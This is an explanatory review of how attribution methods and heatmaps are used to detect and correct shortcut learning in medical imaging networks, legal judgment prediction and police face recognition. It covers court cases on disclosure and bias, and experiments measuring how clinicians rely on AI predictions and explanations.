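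These networks had been trained to predict race, so the study shows that the information is available. Whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses it is a separate question. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed OSCAR, the comparison of block rankings mentioned earlier, for cases like this, and tried it on patients' sex. Besides the network under audit, it uses two others. The first is a baseline network, which makes the same diagnosis but learned from data in which the disease was about equally common in men and women. The second predicts the patient's sex. The test then has four steps:

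1. Compute a heatmap for every test image from each of the three networks.
2. Divide all the images into the same blocks, and rank the blocks in each image by their average score.
3. Take the median rank of each block over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the audited network's ranking, and from the sex network's, whatever the baseline's ranking can predict. Then correlate what is left.

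This partial correlation is close to 1 if the audited network and the network that predicts sex differ from the baseline in the same blocks and in the same direction. Controlling for the baseline helps with the problem seen in Clark and colleagues' study, where watermarks stood out whether or not they had been a shortcut. A conspicuous part of the image should also stand out in the baseline's maps, and step 4 removes much of that shared pattern.

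In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained the audited network to detect fluid around the lungs, using 4,975 films of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without fluid and 25 of men with it. They then divided a balanced test set into four groups by sex and diagnosis. Accuracy in the worst group was 26% with one network design and 35% with another, and the partial correlations were about 0.9 and 0.8. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, accuracy in the worst group rose and the correlation fell. For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where they also tied the diagnosis to sex, the correlation was 0.89.

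A simpler audit, which tests whether the patient's sex can be predicted from the values inside the diagnostic networks, would have missed this difference. When the researchers tried this with the first design, it worked almost equally well for the heavily biased network (an AUC of 0.92) and the balanced one (0.91). A network can therefore carry information about a patient's sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

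OSCAR also produces a map of the blocks that contributed most to the correlation. In photographs of faces, where the researchers had tied hair colour to gender, the largest contributions came mostly from the lower part of the face. In the chest films, the contributions were spread widely. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be one reason, but caution that the network may not work in a way that makes sense to people.

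They then tried to use these maps to repair the networks by weakening features from the suspect regions during prediction. On the faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75% with the first design and from 17% to 38% with the second. On the chest films it changed little, rising from 26% to 30% in one network and falling from 35% to 33% in the other. The researchers say that strengthening or weakening fixed regions is too crude for the chest films because fluid does not always appear in the same part of the film.

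For an audit, this method is clearly better than inspecting single heatmaps. It gives a figure that a regulator can test statistically, and the correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks from different random starting points. But the auditor must already suspect a particular attribute and have it recorded for each patient. The images must also be aligned so that each block shows roughly the same anatomy in everyone. A shortcut that affects only a small group of patients could disappear in the median. The rankings also come from ordinary heatmaps (Grad-CAM by default), so inaccurate heatmaps will make the audit unreliable.

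### Training a network to ignore a region

A developer who knows where a shortcut lies can train the network not to use it. The original method, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published in 2017 as "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × Σ (mᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + a penalty on large weights

Here the mask m is 1 for pixels that the network should ignore and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pushes the gradient towards zero over a patch or a hospital's mark.

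The penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, so a slight change to the patch may bring the network's sensitivity back. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) instead penalise the largest gradient that the masked pixels can have within a set distance of the image. Finding that maximum exactly is not feasible for a deep network, so they approximate it by trying random changes, searching for the worst change, or calculating an upper limit.

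This makes the gradient more useful than in an ordinary heatmap, because the developer can use it to limit how far the model's output could move. If the gradient over the masked pixels never exceeds δ within a distance ε of the input, then changing those pixels by up to ε cannot move the output by more than δ × ε.

Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, so a network could learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. The table gives the average accuracy over three groups (harmless lesions with a patch, harmless lesions without one, and cancers) and the lowest accuracy in any one group.

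| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82% | 52% |
| Original gradient penalty | 73% | 63% |
| New penalty, random changes | 87% | 78% |
| New penalty, search for the worst change | 86% | 67% |
| New penalty, calculated upper limit | 85% | 72% |

The original penalty improved the result for the worst group but lowered the average. According to the researchers, it had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. The new versions improved both results. However, none of the three groups isolates patients with a patch beside a cancer, who would be most at risk from this shortcut.

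All of these methods need someone to mark the shortcut in advance, though not in every image. In tests with artificial shortcuts, masks for a fifth of the training images were enough, and fewer than half of the skin photographs had one. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they taught the network to ignore part of the real evidence, while masks that were too small did little harm. If the developer masks only some of the shortcuts in the data, the network may come to rely more on the others.

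In a side experiment, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of images with masks and left the general penalty on large weights unchanged. The methods that used this general penalty did about equally well however many masks they had. Some of the improvement that earlier studies credited to better explanations from the attribution penalty may therefore have come from making the whole network smoother.

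### What five repairs needed to know

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network after training, under conditions a hospital might face. One task was to detect metastatic breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The researchers used only 1,000 images for training and validation, and arranged them so that colour predicted the diagnosis 98% of the time. Each of the two rare combinations of colour and diagnosis had eight training images and two validation images. The uncorrected network scored 99% on the validation images and 55% on a balanced test set.

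In a second version of this task, colour was misleading for only one of the two diagnoses. Another task, judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut. Maturity depends on a follicle's layers of cells, but mature follicles are usually larger, so the network could rely on size instead.

The table gives average accuracy over the four combinations of diagnosis and shortcut, which the study calls groups. The figures for the first four repairs come from experiments where the researchers supplied the correct group labels.

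| Repair | What it does | What it needs in advance | Cancer, both diagnoses skewed | Cancer, one diagnosis skewed | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for a balanced set | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on the groups that do badly | Group labels for all images | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
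| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal values | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images with corrected labels | An expert to judge the altered images | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

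Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method across the study, with the best average in six of nine settings. A program alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the correct diagnosis has changed too. If only the colour has changed, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This gives the network many new examples in which the shortcut leads to the wrong diagnosis.

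The expert in these experiments was another network trained on balanced data, which few hospitals would have. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images in the cancer task, four for each original. The method also failed completely in the second version of that task. The researchers could not find out why, because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes specialist knowledge.

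Delzer and Bender conclude that repairs based on explanation methods generally do better than other repairs. This result bears only indirectly on feature attribution, because the most successful method uses counterfactual images and the two ClArC methods work on directions inside the network. Heatmaps were used at an earlier stage, to obtain the group labels when nobody had recorded them.

For that purpose the researchers used spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the attribution maps for a whole dataset into clusters of similar maps. A person then examines the clusters and decides which represent a shortcut. The method worked reliably only on artificial images in which the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand. They admit that someone who did not already know the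 shortcut might not have found the same clusters.

For the first version of the cancer task, the researchers could not obtain usable labels because the maps clustered around a black bar that covered part of a few images, instead of around the colour. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue and nobody had planted it, so finding it would have been useful to an auditor, but it distracted from the planned repair.

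Errors in the labels could make a repair harmful. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised the average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from the heatmap clusters. The researchers attribute the drop more to how they chose the final version than to the method itself. They trained many versions and kept the one that did best on the validation images, some of which had the wrong group label.

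The shortage of counterexamples was a problem even when the labels were correct, because a version could look successful by chance when a rare group had only two validation images. The follicle data had at least 93 training images in every group, and on that data deep feature reweighting, the simplest and fastest of the five repairs, came within 1.2 percentage points of the best.

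## Studies of legal and police systems

The tests that exposed shortcuts in clinical networks apply to legal and police systems only if those systems are deep networks. Face recognition systems are, and so are many models that predict a court's decision from a written account of the facts. COMPAS, the best-known risk software in American sentencing, is not a deep network. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explains in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from one to ten. A defence expert in that case compared it to insurers' risk assessments.

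Face recognition networks and COMPAS are opaque for different reasons. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it matched two faces. COMPAS is opaque because its developer, Northpointe, treats the way it weighs the factors as a trade secret, though the company could publish the weights. Evidence that heatmaps mislead therefore does not apply to COMPAS, and studies of COMPAS's errors do not show whether attributions work on deep networks.

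### Predicting cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the ban on torture. Each judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs. Researchers train a network to predict, from these paragraphs alone, which articles the applicant said were violated or which ones the court found violated. The network, which includes a language model called BERT, produces a probability for each article without applying legal rules or precedents.

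In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues chose the easier task of predicting the allegations. They used rationale extraction, so their network had to select about 30% of the paragraphs and predict from those. The best version had an F1 of 72.8 out of 100 with the full text, 70.5 with only the selected paragraphs, and 55.9 with only the rejected ones. Random guessing scored 30.8. The selected paragraphs were nearly sufficient for the prediction, but the rejected ones also contained much of the information.

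However, the prediction may not rest on the selected paragraphs alone. The network combines information across paragraphs before it selects any, so its representation of a selected paragraph can include information from rejected ones. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks this way.

A lawyer with experience of the court then marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations in 50 cases. If the lawyer marked k paragraphs in a case, the agreement score is the percentage of the network's top k that the lawyer had also marked. The best version averaged 53.6, against 35.1 for a random selection. Its recurring mistakes included treating references to medical examinations as support for a torture claim, and appeals to higher courts as support for a claim of unlawful detention, even when the text contained no concrete evidence of either.

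The agreement score may understate how convincing the selections were, because the lawyer marked every relevant paragraph but thought that some of them would often have been enough. Because the score measures plausibility, a network could also score well by selecting the same paragraphs as a lawyer for reasons that no lawyer would accept.

### Cues with no legal meaning

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that networks predicting the court's decisions relied on legally irrelevant cues in the text. In one dataset, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds without examining the complaint. The dataset labelled them as cases without a violation. Almost all of them opened with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality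 and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information was in a separate section that the dataset left out. That section contained the first numbered paragraphs, so the facts of admissible cases began at a higher paragraph number.

A network could therefore score well by using the paragraph numbers. The ordinary network's F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2 when the researchers removed these numbers from the test cases. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case with a violation also flipped trained networks' predictions.

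To find more such cues, the researchers trained decision trees, which are simple enough to read, to predict the outcome from single words and short phrases. A legal expert sorted the most predictive words into relevant and irrelevant ones. The researchers then attached small extra networks that tried to recover the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the accused state from the main network's internal values. They trained the main network to minimise

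prediction error − Σ λₖ × (error in recovering cue k)

so that it learned to predict the outcome while making the cues hard to recover.

The researchers measured the effect by adding up the Integrated Gradients scores in each paragraph and comparing the highest-scoring paragraphs with an expert's choices. The table gives the agreement scores on 50 test cases for each task.

| What the network predicts | Random choice | Ordinary training | Paragraph numbers removed | Other cues suppressed as well |
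|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the court found any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles the applicant relied on | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles the court found violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles found violated, when the network also receives the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

On the first task, the ordinary network predicted well, but its attributions matched the expert's choices only slightly better than a random selection. Suppressing the cues raised agreement with the expert on every task and changed accuracy very little. However, the gains were small. Each score had a standard error of about three points, and on the last task the gain from suppressing the other cues was not statistically significant.

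The strongest evidence in this study comes from changing the text. F1 fell and predictions flipped, which shows directly that the networks used the numbering and the word "represented". The decision trees and the expert identified most of the irrelevant words, and Integrated Gradients later gave many of them high scores. Developers therefore have reason to start with a simple model and a lawyer, then use attributions to check whether the deep network relies on the same words.

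As with heatmaps and radiologists' outlines, either the network or the attribution could be responsible for agreement below 50. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the network still relies on other irrelevant cues. Lawyers may also disagree with each other. The researchers knew of no study measuring how often experts on this court choose the same paragraphs, so it is unclear how far 46 is from the best achievable score.

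### When the court writes the facts

Even perfect agreement with a lawyer would not show that the model's grounds were appropriate, because court staff draft the facts during the proceedings and finalise them only after the judges have decided. According to Santosh and colleagues, the court may stress the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation, and their efforts to improve when it does not. It also sometimes highlights facts that make a case resemble an earlier one or set it apart.

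Suppose a network predicts "no violation" and the attribution highlights a paragraph about a government's reforms. A lawyer would rightly call the paragraph relevant, but court staff may have included it, or described the reforms at length, because the judges had already decided for the government. The paragraph would then be partly a consequence of the decision, as a chest drain is a consequence of the diagnosis. The attribution can't show whether the network relies on the reforms themselves or on how the staff wrote about them, because the highlighted words are the same either way.

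The paragraph is appropriate in two of the three senses, because it is relevant and the law permits a judge to consider it. But its value as a predictor may not be stable, since an applicant who wants a forecast has no such summary yet. The accused state's identity can predict the outcome, because applicants bring certain complaints more often against certain governments, but a judge is not allowed to find a violation on that basis.

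A better test would use documents written before the ruling, such as the application itself. Santosh and colleagues cite research by Medvedeva and colleagues, who call this task forecasting and find it harder than classifying finished judgments. Accuracy on finished judgments and attributions computed from those judgments are both poor guides for a law firm deciding whether to bring a case.

### Explaining a match between two faces

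Police use face recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person with photographs of known people. The Court of Appeal describes the main steps in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about live cameras in Cardiff. The software finds a face in the picture, converts its features into numbers, compares them with the numbers for each face on a list, and produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software reports a possible match. The manufacturer suggests a threshold, but most systems let the user change it.

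Written as a formula, a common similarity score is

s(a, b) = the cosine similarity of F(a) and F(b)

where a and b are the two photographs and F(a) is the list of numbers that the network computes for a. Cosine similarity is highest when the two lists point in the same direction.

A classification network has a separate output for each class, so a heatmap can show which parts of an X-ray counted towards pneumonia. A face comparison network instead gives a similarity score for a pair of images. A scar on one face raises the score only if the other face has something like it, so the same surveillance picture can have a different heatmap for each person it is compared with. A useful explanation also has to show the regions that make the faces less alike.

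*Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) removes the same part of the face, such as the nose, from both photographs and recomputes their similarity score. If the score falls, the noses had made the faces look alike, and if it rises, they had made them look different. The method removes the part from both photographs because covering it in only one would create a new difference between them, such as a grey patch against a nose.

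A database search ranks one candidate above another because of the difference between their similarity scores, s(a, b) − s(a, c). An attribution map for the first pair alone does not explain that difference.

Researchers test these maps mainly by deletion and insertion, in three versions:

- *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) removes the highest-scoring pixels until the similarity falls below the threshold, and records what share of the pixels that took. It also adds pixels until the score rises above the threshold.
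- *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023) removes or restores pixels throughout a dataset and measures how the accuracy of matching changes.
- *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) adds a test for database searches, which measures how often the right person still appears near the top of the list. For this it averages the maps of the searched photograph over its closest candidates, so the test does not evaluate the map for any single candidate.

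These scores have the weaknesses already described for other images, and the details of the test can affect how methods rank. *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024) found that gradient methods, which highlight scattered pixels, often had unbalanced deletion and insertion scores. It therefore blurred every map before testing. This may be fair, but the scores then describe the blurred maps rather than the originals.

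*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) compared its own method, which uses small patches of the face, with an earlier method called xFace. xFace needed 2,260 runs of the network to produce one map, and its scores on some pairs were no better than chance. The comparison used only genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person), so it did not test false matches between different people, the kind of error involved in a wrongful arrest.

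### Why a map cannot give the chance of a false match

The Court of Appeal describes the similarity score as indicating the likelihood that two faces match, which is true only in the sense that a higher score makes a match more likely. Michael King, a biometrics expert whose brief the New Jersey Supreme Court summarises in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), explains that the scores depend on each system's algorithm and are not statistical confidence levels in the usual sense. He adds that police may set a low threshold so that a search always returns a full list of candidates.

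The chance of a false match also depends on how many people the software searches. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people (an invented figure). A search of 49 million photographs would then produce about 490 false matches, whether or not the right person was in the database. Even a faithful heatmap might not distinguish any of the 490 from a true match, because they all resemble the person in the picture enough to pass the system's threshold.

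To estimate the risk of a false match, a court needs the size of the database and the error rate at the threshold the police used, measured on pictures of similar quality and people of the defendant's sex and ethnicity. The two photographs don't provide this information. An attribution map could still discredit a match by showing that the similarity came from a cap or a shadow.

### Loomis and the secret weights

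Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment program, rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores without knowing how the program weighed the factors. He also objected to its use of gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores without requiring Northpointe to disclose the weights. It reasoned that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could correct any errors. One answer gave his number of previous arrests as 12. However, the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether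 an offender can safely live under supervision.

Loomis could check that the figure of 12 arrests was right, but not how many points it had added to his score. An attribution would have shown him this, but publishing the weights would have served him better, since anyone could then have calculated the effect of each answer without a post-hoc method.

Either kind of disclosure would still have required a comparison group, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. A defence expert, David Thompson, told the trial court that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

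The court also required any report that contains a COMPAS score to carry four warnings: the tool's weights are secret, nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change. An attribution is relevant to the first warning, but addressing the other three requires data on many defendants.

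### Bridges and the missing bias test

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its scanning of faces in public. The force used live face recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. On one day in a Cardiff shopping street, the software produced ten possible matches, two of them false.

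The Court of Appeal found the use unlawful. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, lists three grounds: the interference with private life was not "in accordance with law", the force's assessment of the data protection risks was inadequate, and the force had not met its duty to consider equality. The Law Gazette reports that, on the last ground, the court held that the force had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias.

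The information at issue was the software's error rates for different groups. In *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections*, written for Liberty, which supported Bridges, Goulding (2021) says there was no access to the manufacturer's information and no proper testing. She concludes from the judgment that a public body cannot meet the equality duty by pointing to a lack of evidence.

An attribution would not have helped because Bridges complained that the cameras had scanned him, not that they had matched him with someone else, so there was no match to explain. Attribution maps also cannot replace a bias test, since they could look the same for women and men, or for Black and white people, while the software made far more errors in one group. To test for bias, the force would have had to run the system on people whose identity it already knew and count the errors in each group.

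### Williams and the blurred picture

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for a theft he did not commit and held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest resulting from a false face match. According to Criminal Legal News, the software used two algorithms to compare a still from a shop's camera with 49 million photographs. The results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the footage.

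Police requested an arrest warrant without including the still or disclosing that it was dark and blurred, with a partly hidden face turned away from the camera, according to the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*. The detective had not checked Williams's whereabouts. If he had, he would have learned that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023).

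A heatmap might have shown that the match relied on a few dark pixels. But a magistrate could have seen reason to doubt the match from the still alone, and colouring the face with a heatmap could have made a poor image look more informative than it was.

Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that detectives can no longer request an arrest warrant on the basis of a face match, even with a line-up identification, unless they also have independent evidence. They must also record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up as a lead.

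That last requirement tests whether a match is robust. If the database holds five photographs of a man and the software returns only one, the match may depend on the lighting or angle of that photograph. The test requires no access to the network, and a defence lawyer can explain the result to a jury in a sentence.

### Arteaga, Miles and the right to inspect

New Jersey's courts have dealt most directly with what a defendant may see. In 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York at gunpoint. State analysts searched for a match to a still from the surveillance video and found none. A New York City detective then took another still from the footage, searched with it, and found Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two shop employees later picked Arteaga from sets of photographs.

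Francisco Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items of information about the facial recognition technology used in his robbery case. Prosecutors supplied two, and the trial judge refused the request for the rest. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered prosecutors to provide the other eleven because the defence needed them to test the technology's reliability. The ruling came three and a half years after the robbery. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) reports that a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until his trial.

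In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court narrowed this approach in the case of Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder. The court unanimously declined to set one fixed list for every case and distinguished basic information from trade secrets.

| Information | New Jersey Appellate Division, Arteaga | New Jersey Supreme Court, Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the software | Ordered | Ordered |
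| Source code | Ordered | Not at this stage |
| Facial marks that the system measures, with their weights | Ordered | Not mentioned among the items to disclose |
| Error rates | Ordered, with the way they were calculated | Ordered, including publicly available documents |
| Photograph used for the search, and edited copies | Ordered | Ordered |
| List of candidates with their scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
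| Details of the database | Ordered | Ordered in basic form |
| Analyst's notes and qualifications | Ordered | Ordered |

The request for facial marks and their weights is the closest to a request for an attribution. It suits software that measures fixed distances between points on a face. A deep network has no list of marks and weights, because each number it computes can depend on much of the image. The nearest equivalent would be an attribution map for the particular pair of photographs. In Arteaga's case the robber wore a hat, and a map that attributed much of the match to the hat would have been valuable to the defence.

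Other items on the list would probably have helped Arteaga more. A search using one still had found no match and a search using another had returned his name, although the two searches may also have used different software and databases. With the original pictures and any edited copies, an expert could search with more stills from the same video and see how often his name came up. For Miles, the list of candidates mattered most. One search had ranked him only eighth out of ten, and the court noted that the other candidates could support an argument that someone else was guilty.

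The source code would not by itself explain a match, because a deep network stores what it has learned in its weights. Miles's lawyer told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be. The Supreme Court left Miles free to ask for it again if he can show a particular need. A defence expert could learn more by covering parts of both photographs, changing the lighting and recording the similarity scores. The expert would need permission to run the software, and that permission was not among the thirteen items.

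## Experiments with doctors and other users

An expert who can run a network and alter its inputs can check a heatmap. A doctor on a ward usually has only the model's answer and perhaps a heatmap, and must decide about the patient. The heatmap's value at that point depends on whether people decide better with it than with the model's answer alone, and whether it helps them reject wrong answers. A study that compares unaided doctors with doctors who receive answers with explanations cannot establish either, because the answers alone could account for the whole improvement.

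### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overriding the answer when it is right. In a hypothetical example, a doctor checks 100 scans for bleeding with help from a model that is right about 80 of them. The doctor over-relies on the model by following it on any of the 20 scans it gets wrong, and under-relies on it by overriding it on any of the other 80.

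| | Doctor agrees with the model | Doctor overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right (80 scans) | 68 correct decisions | 12 errors from under-reliance |
| Model is wrong (20 scans) | 8 errors from over-reliance | 12 correct decisions |

The doctor gets 80 of the 100 scans right. The doctor overrides only 15% of the model's right answers and follows 40% of its wrong ones, but under-reliance still causes 12 of the 20 errors because the model gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

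If a heatmap makes the model more persuasive whether or not the model is right, the doctor might accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 83%, although the doctor would catch only 7 wrong answers instead of 12. With a model that was right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. Higher accuracy in an experiment therefore doesn't show that doctors have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

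A doctor who agrees with a model's advice may not have relied on it, since the doctor may have reached the same answer alone. To account for this, some experiments record a decision before the advice and another after it.

### Biased models with revealing heatmaps

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes giving the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist.

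Each clinician saw nine vignettes. Two came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with a model's predictions. Three of those six used an ordinary model, and three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians (226) also received heatmaps, while the other 231 received only the predictions. In the table, the range after each change is its 95% confidence interval.

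| What the clinician received | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points with the biased models, but the change was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm from those models.

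The heatmaps did show signs of bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. For one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

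According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over a collarbone is a warning only to someone who knows that the map shows what the model based its diagnosis on, and that bone density is a sign of age rather than infection. A clinician who expects the map to show where the disease is may decide that the map is imprecise and accept the model's diagnosis. The diagnosis was also believable, because pneumonia is common in old age. A clinician who noticed the problem would still have had to make the diagnosis without help, after reading a confident wrong answer.

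In that example the map gave a good reason to distrust the output, but attribution failed as a safeguard at the last step, where a person has to act on the map. However, the participants were general hospital staff, and radiologists might have noticed the highlighted bones more often.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Two studies of skin cancer used explanations that were easier for a specialist to interpret. Their system had learned from explanations dermatologists wrote for individual images. For each new mole, it named the recognised signs of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marked where they were, whereas a post-hoc heatmap gives only the location.

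In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the model's answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles diagnosed correctly. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. It did make the dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system, which is a doubtful benefit if the diagnoses are no better.

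In the second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's answers alone to 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Part of that gain may have come from seeing the images a second time. The dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the answers alone, then the same 16 with explanations, and nobody did the two phases in the opposite order. The gain was also small, averaging less than half an image per person.

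Other differences could have contributed. The researchers had added a component to the 2025 system to improve its diagnoses on new images. They also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, and people who know their gaze is being recorded may study an explanation more carefully than they would in a clinic. The 2024 paper mentions an earlier large study in which participants mostly ignored the explanations. The two studies may also have measured much the same small effect, with only one result reaching statistical significance.

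The contrast with Jabbour's results is easier to explain. The dermatologists were specialists in the task, and the explanations used their own vocabulary. More importantly, the figures from the two skin studies are averages across cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The 2025 result is some evidence that explanations improve decisions overall, but it does not show that they help dermatologists reject the model's wrong answers.

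### How much the answer alone contributes

In studies that test a model's predictions and explanations in separate stages, most of the improvement tends to come from the predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. The last increase, of 0.8 points, was not statistically significant. Without the middle stage, the researchers could not have told how much of the 6-point improvement came from the heatmaps.

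In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7 before they saw any explanations.

In a larger trial, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*) recruited 125 people in ten countries to review CT scans for bleeding in the brain. Each person reviewed 50 patients' scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with the model's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The sessions were in random order, which avoided the problem of a fixed order. Answers with annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the more difficult scans that showed bleeding.

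*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. This would raise the accuracy of a doctor who gets 80% of scans right alone to about 88%. But the comparison is with no AI, so the figure includes the effect of the answer itself as well as the annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show whether annotations help doctors reject wrong answers. Correct advice with annotations did not save a significant amount of reading time.

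Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. The advice was right in 80% of cases, so each participant had about 40 chances to override right advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. As in the invented example, under-reliance can then do more harm even if people follow wrong advice quite readily. With a less accurate model, over-reliance could do more harm.

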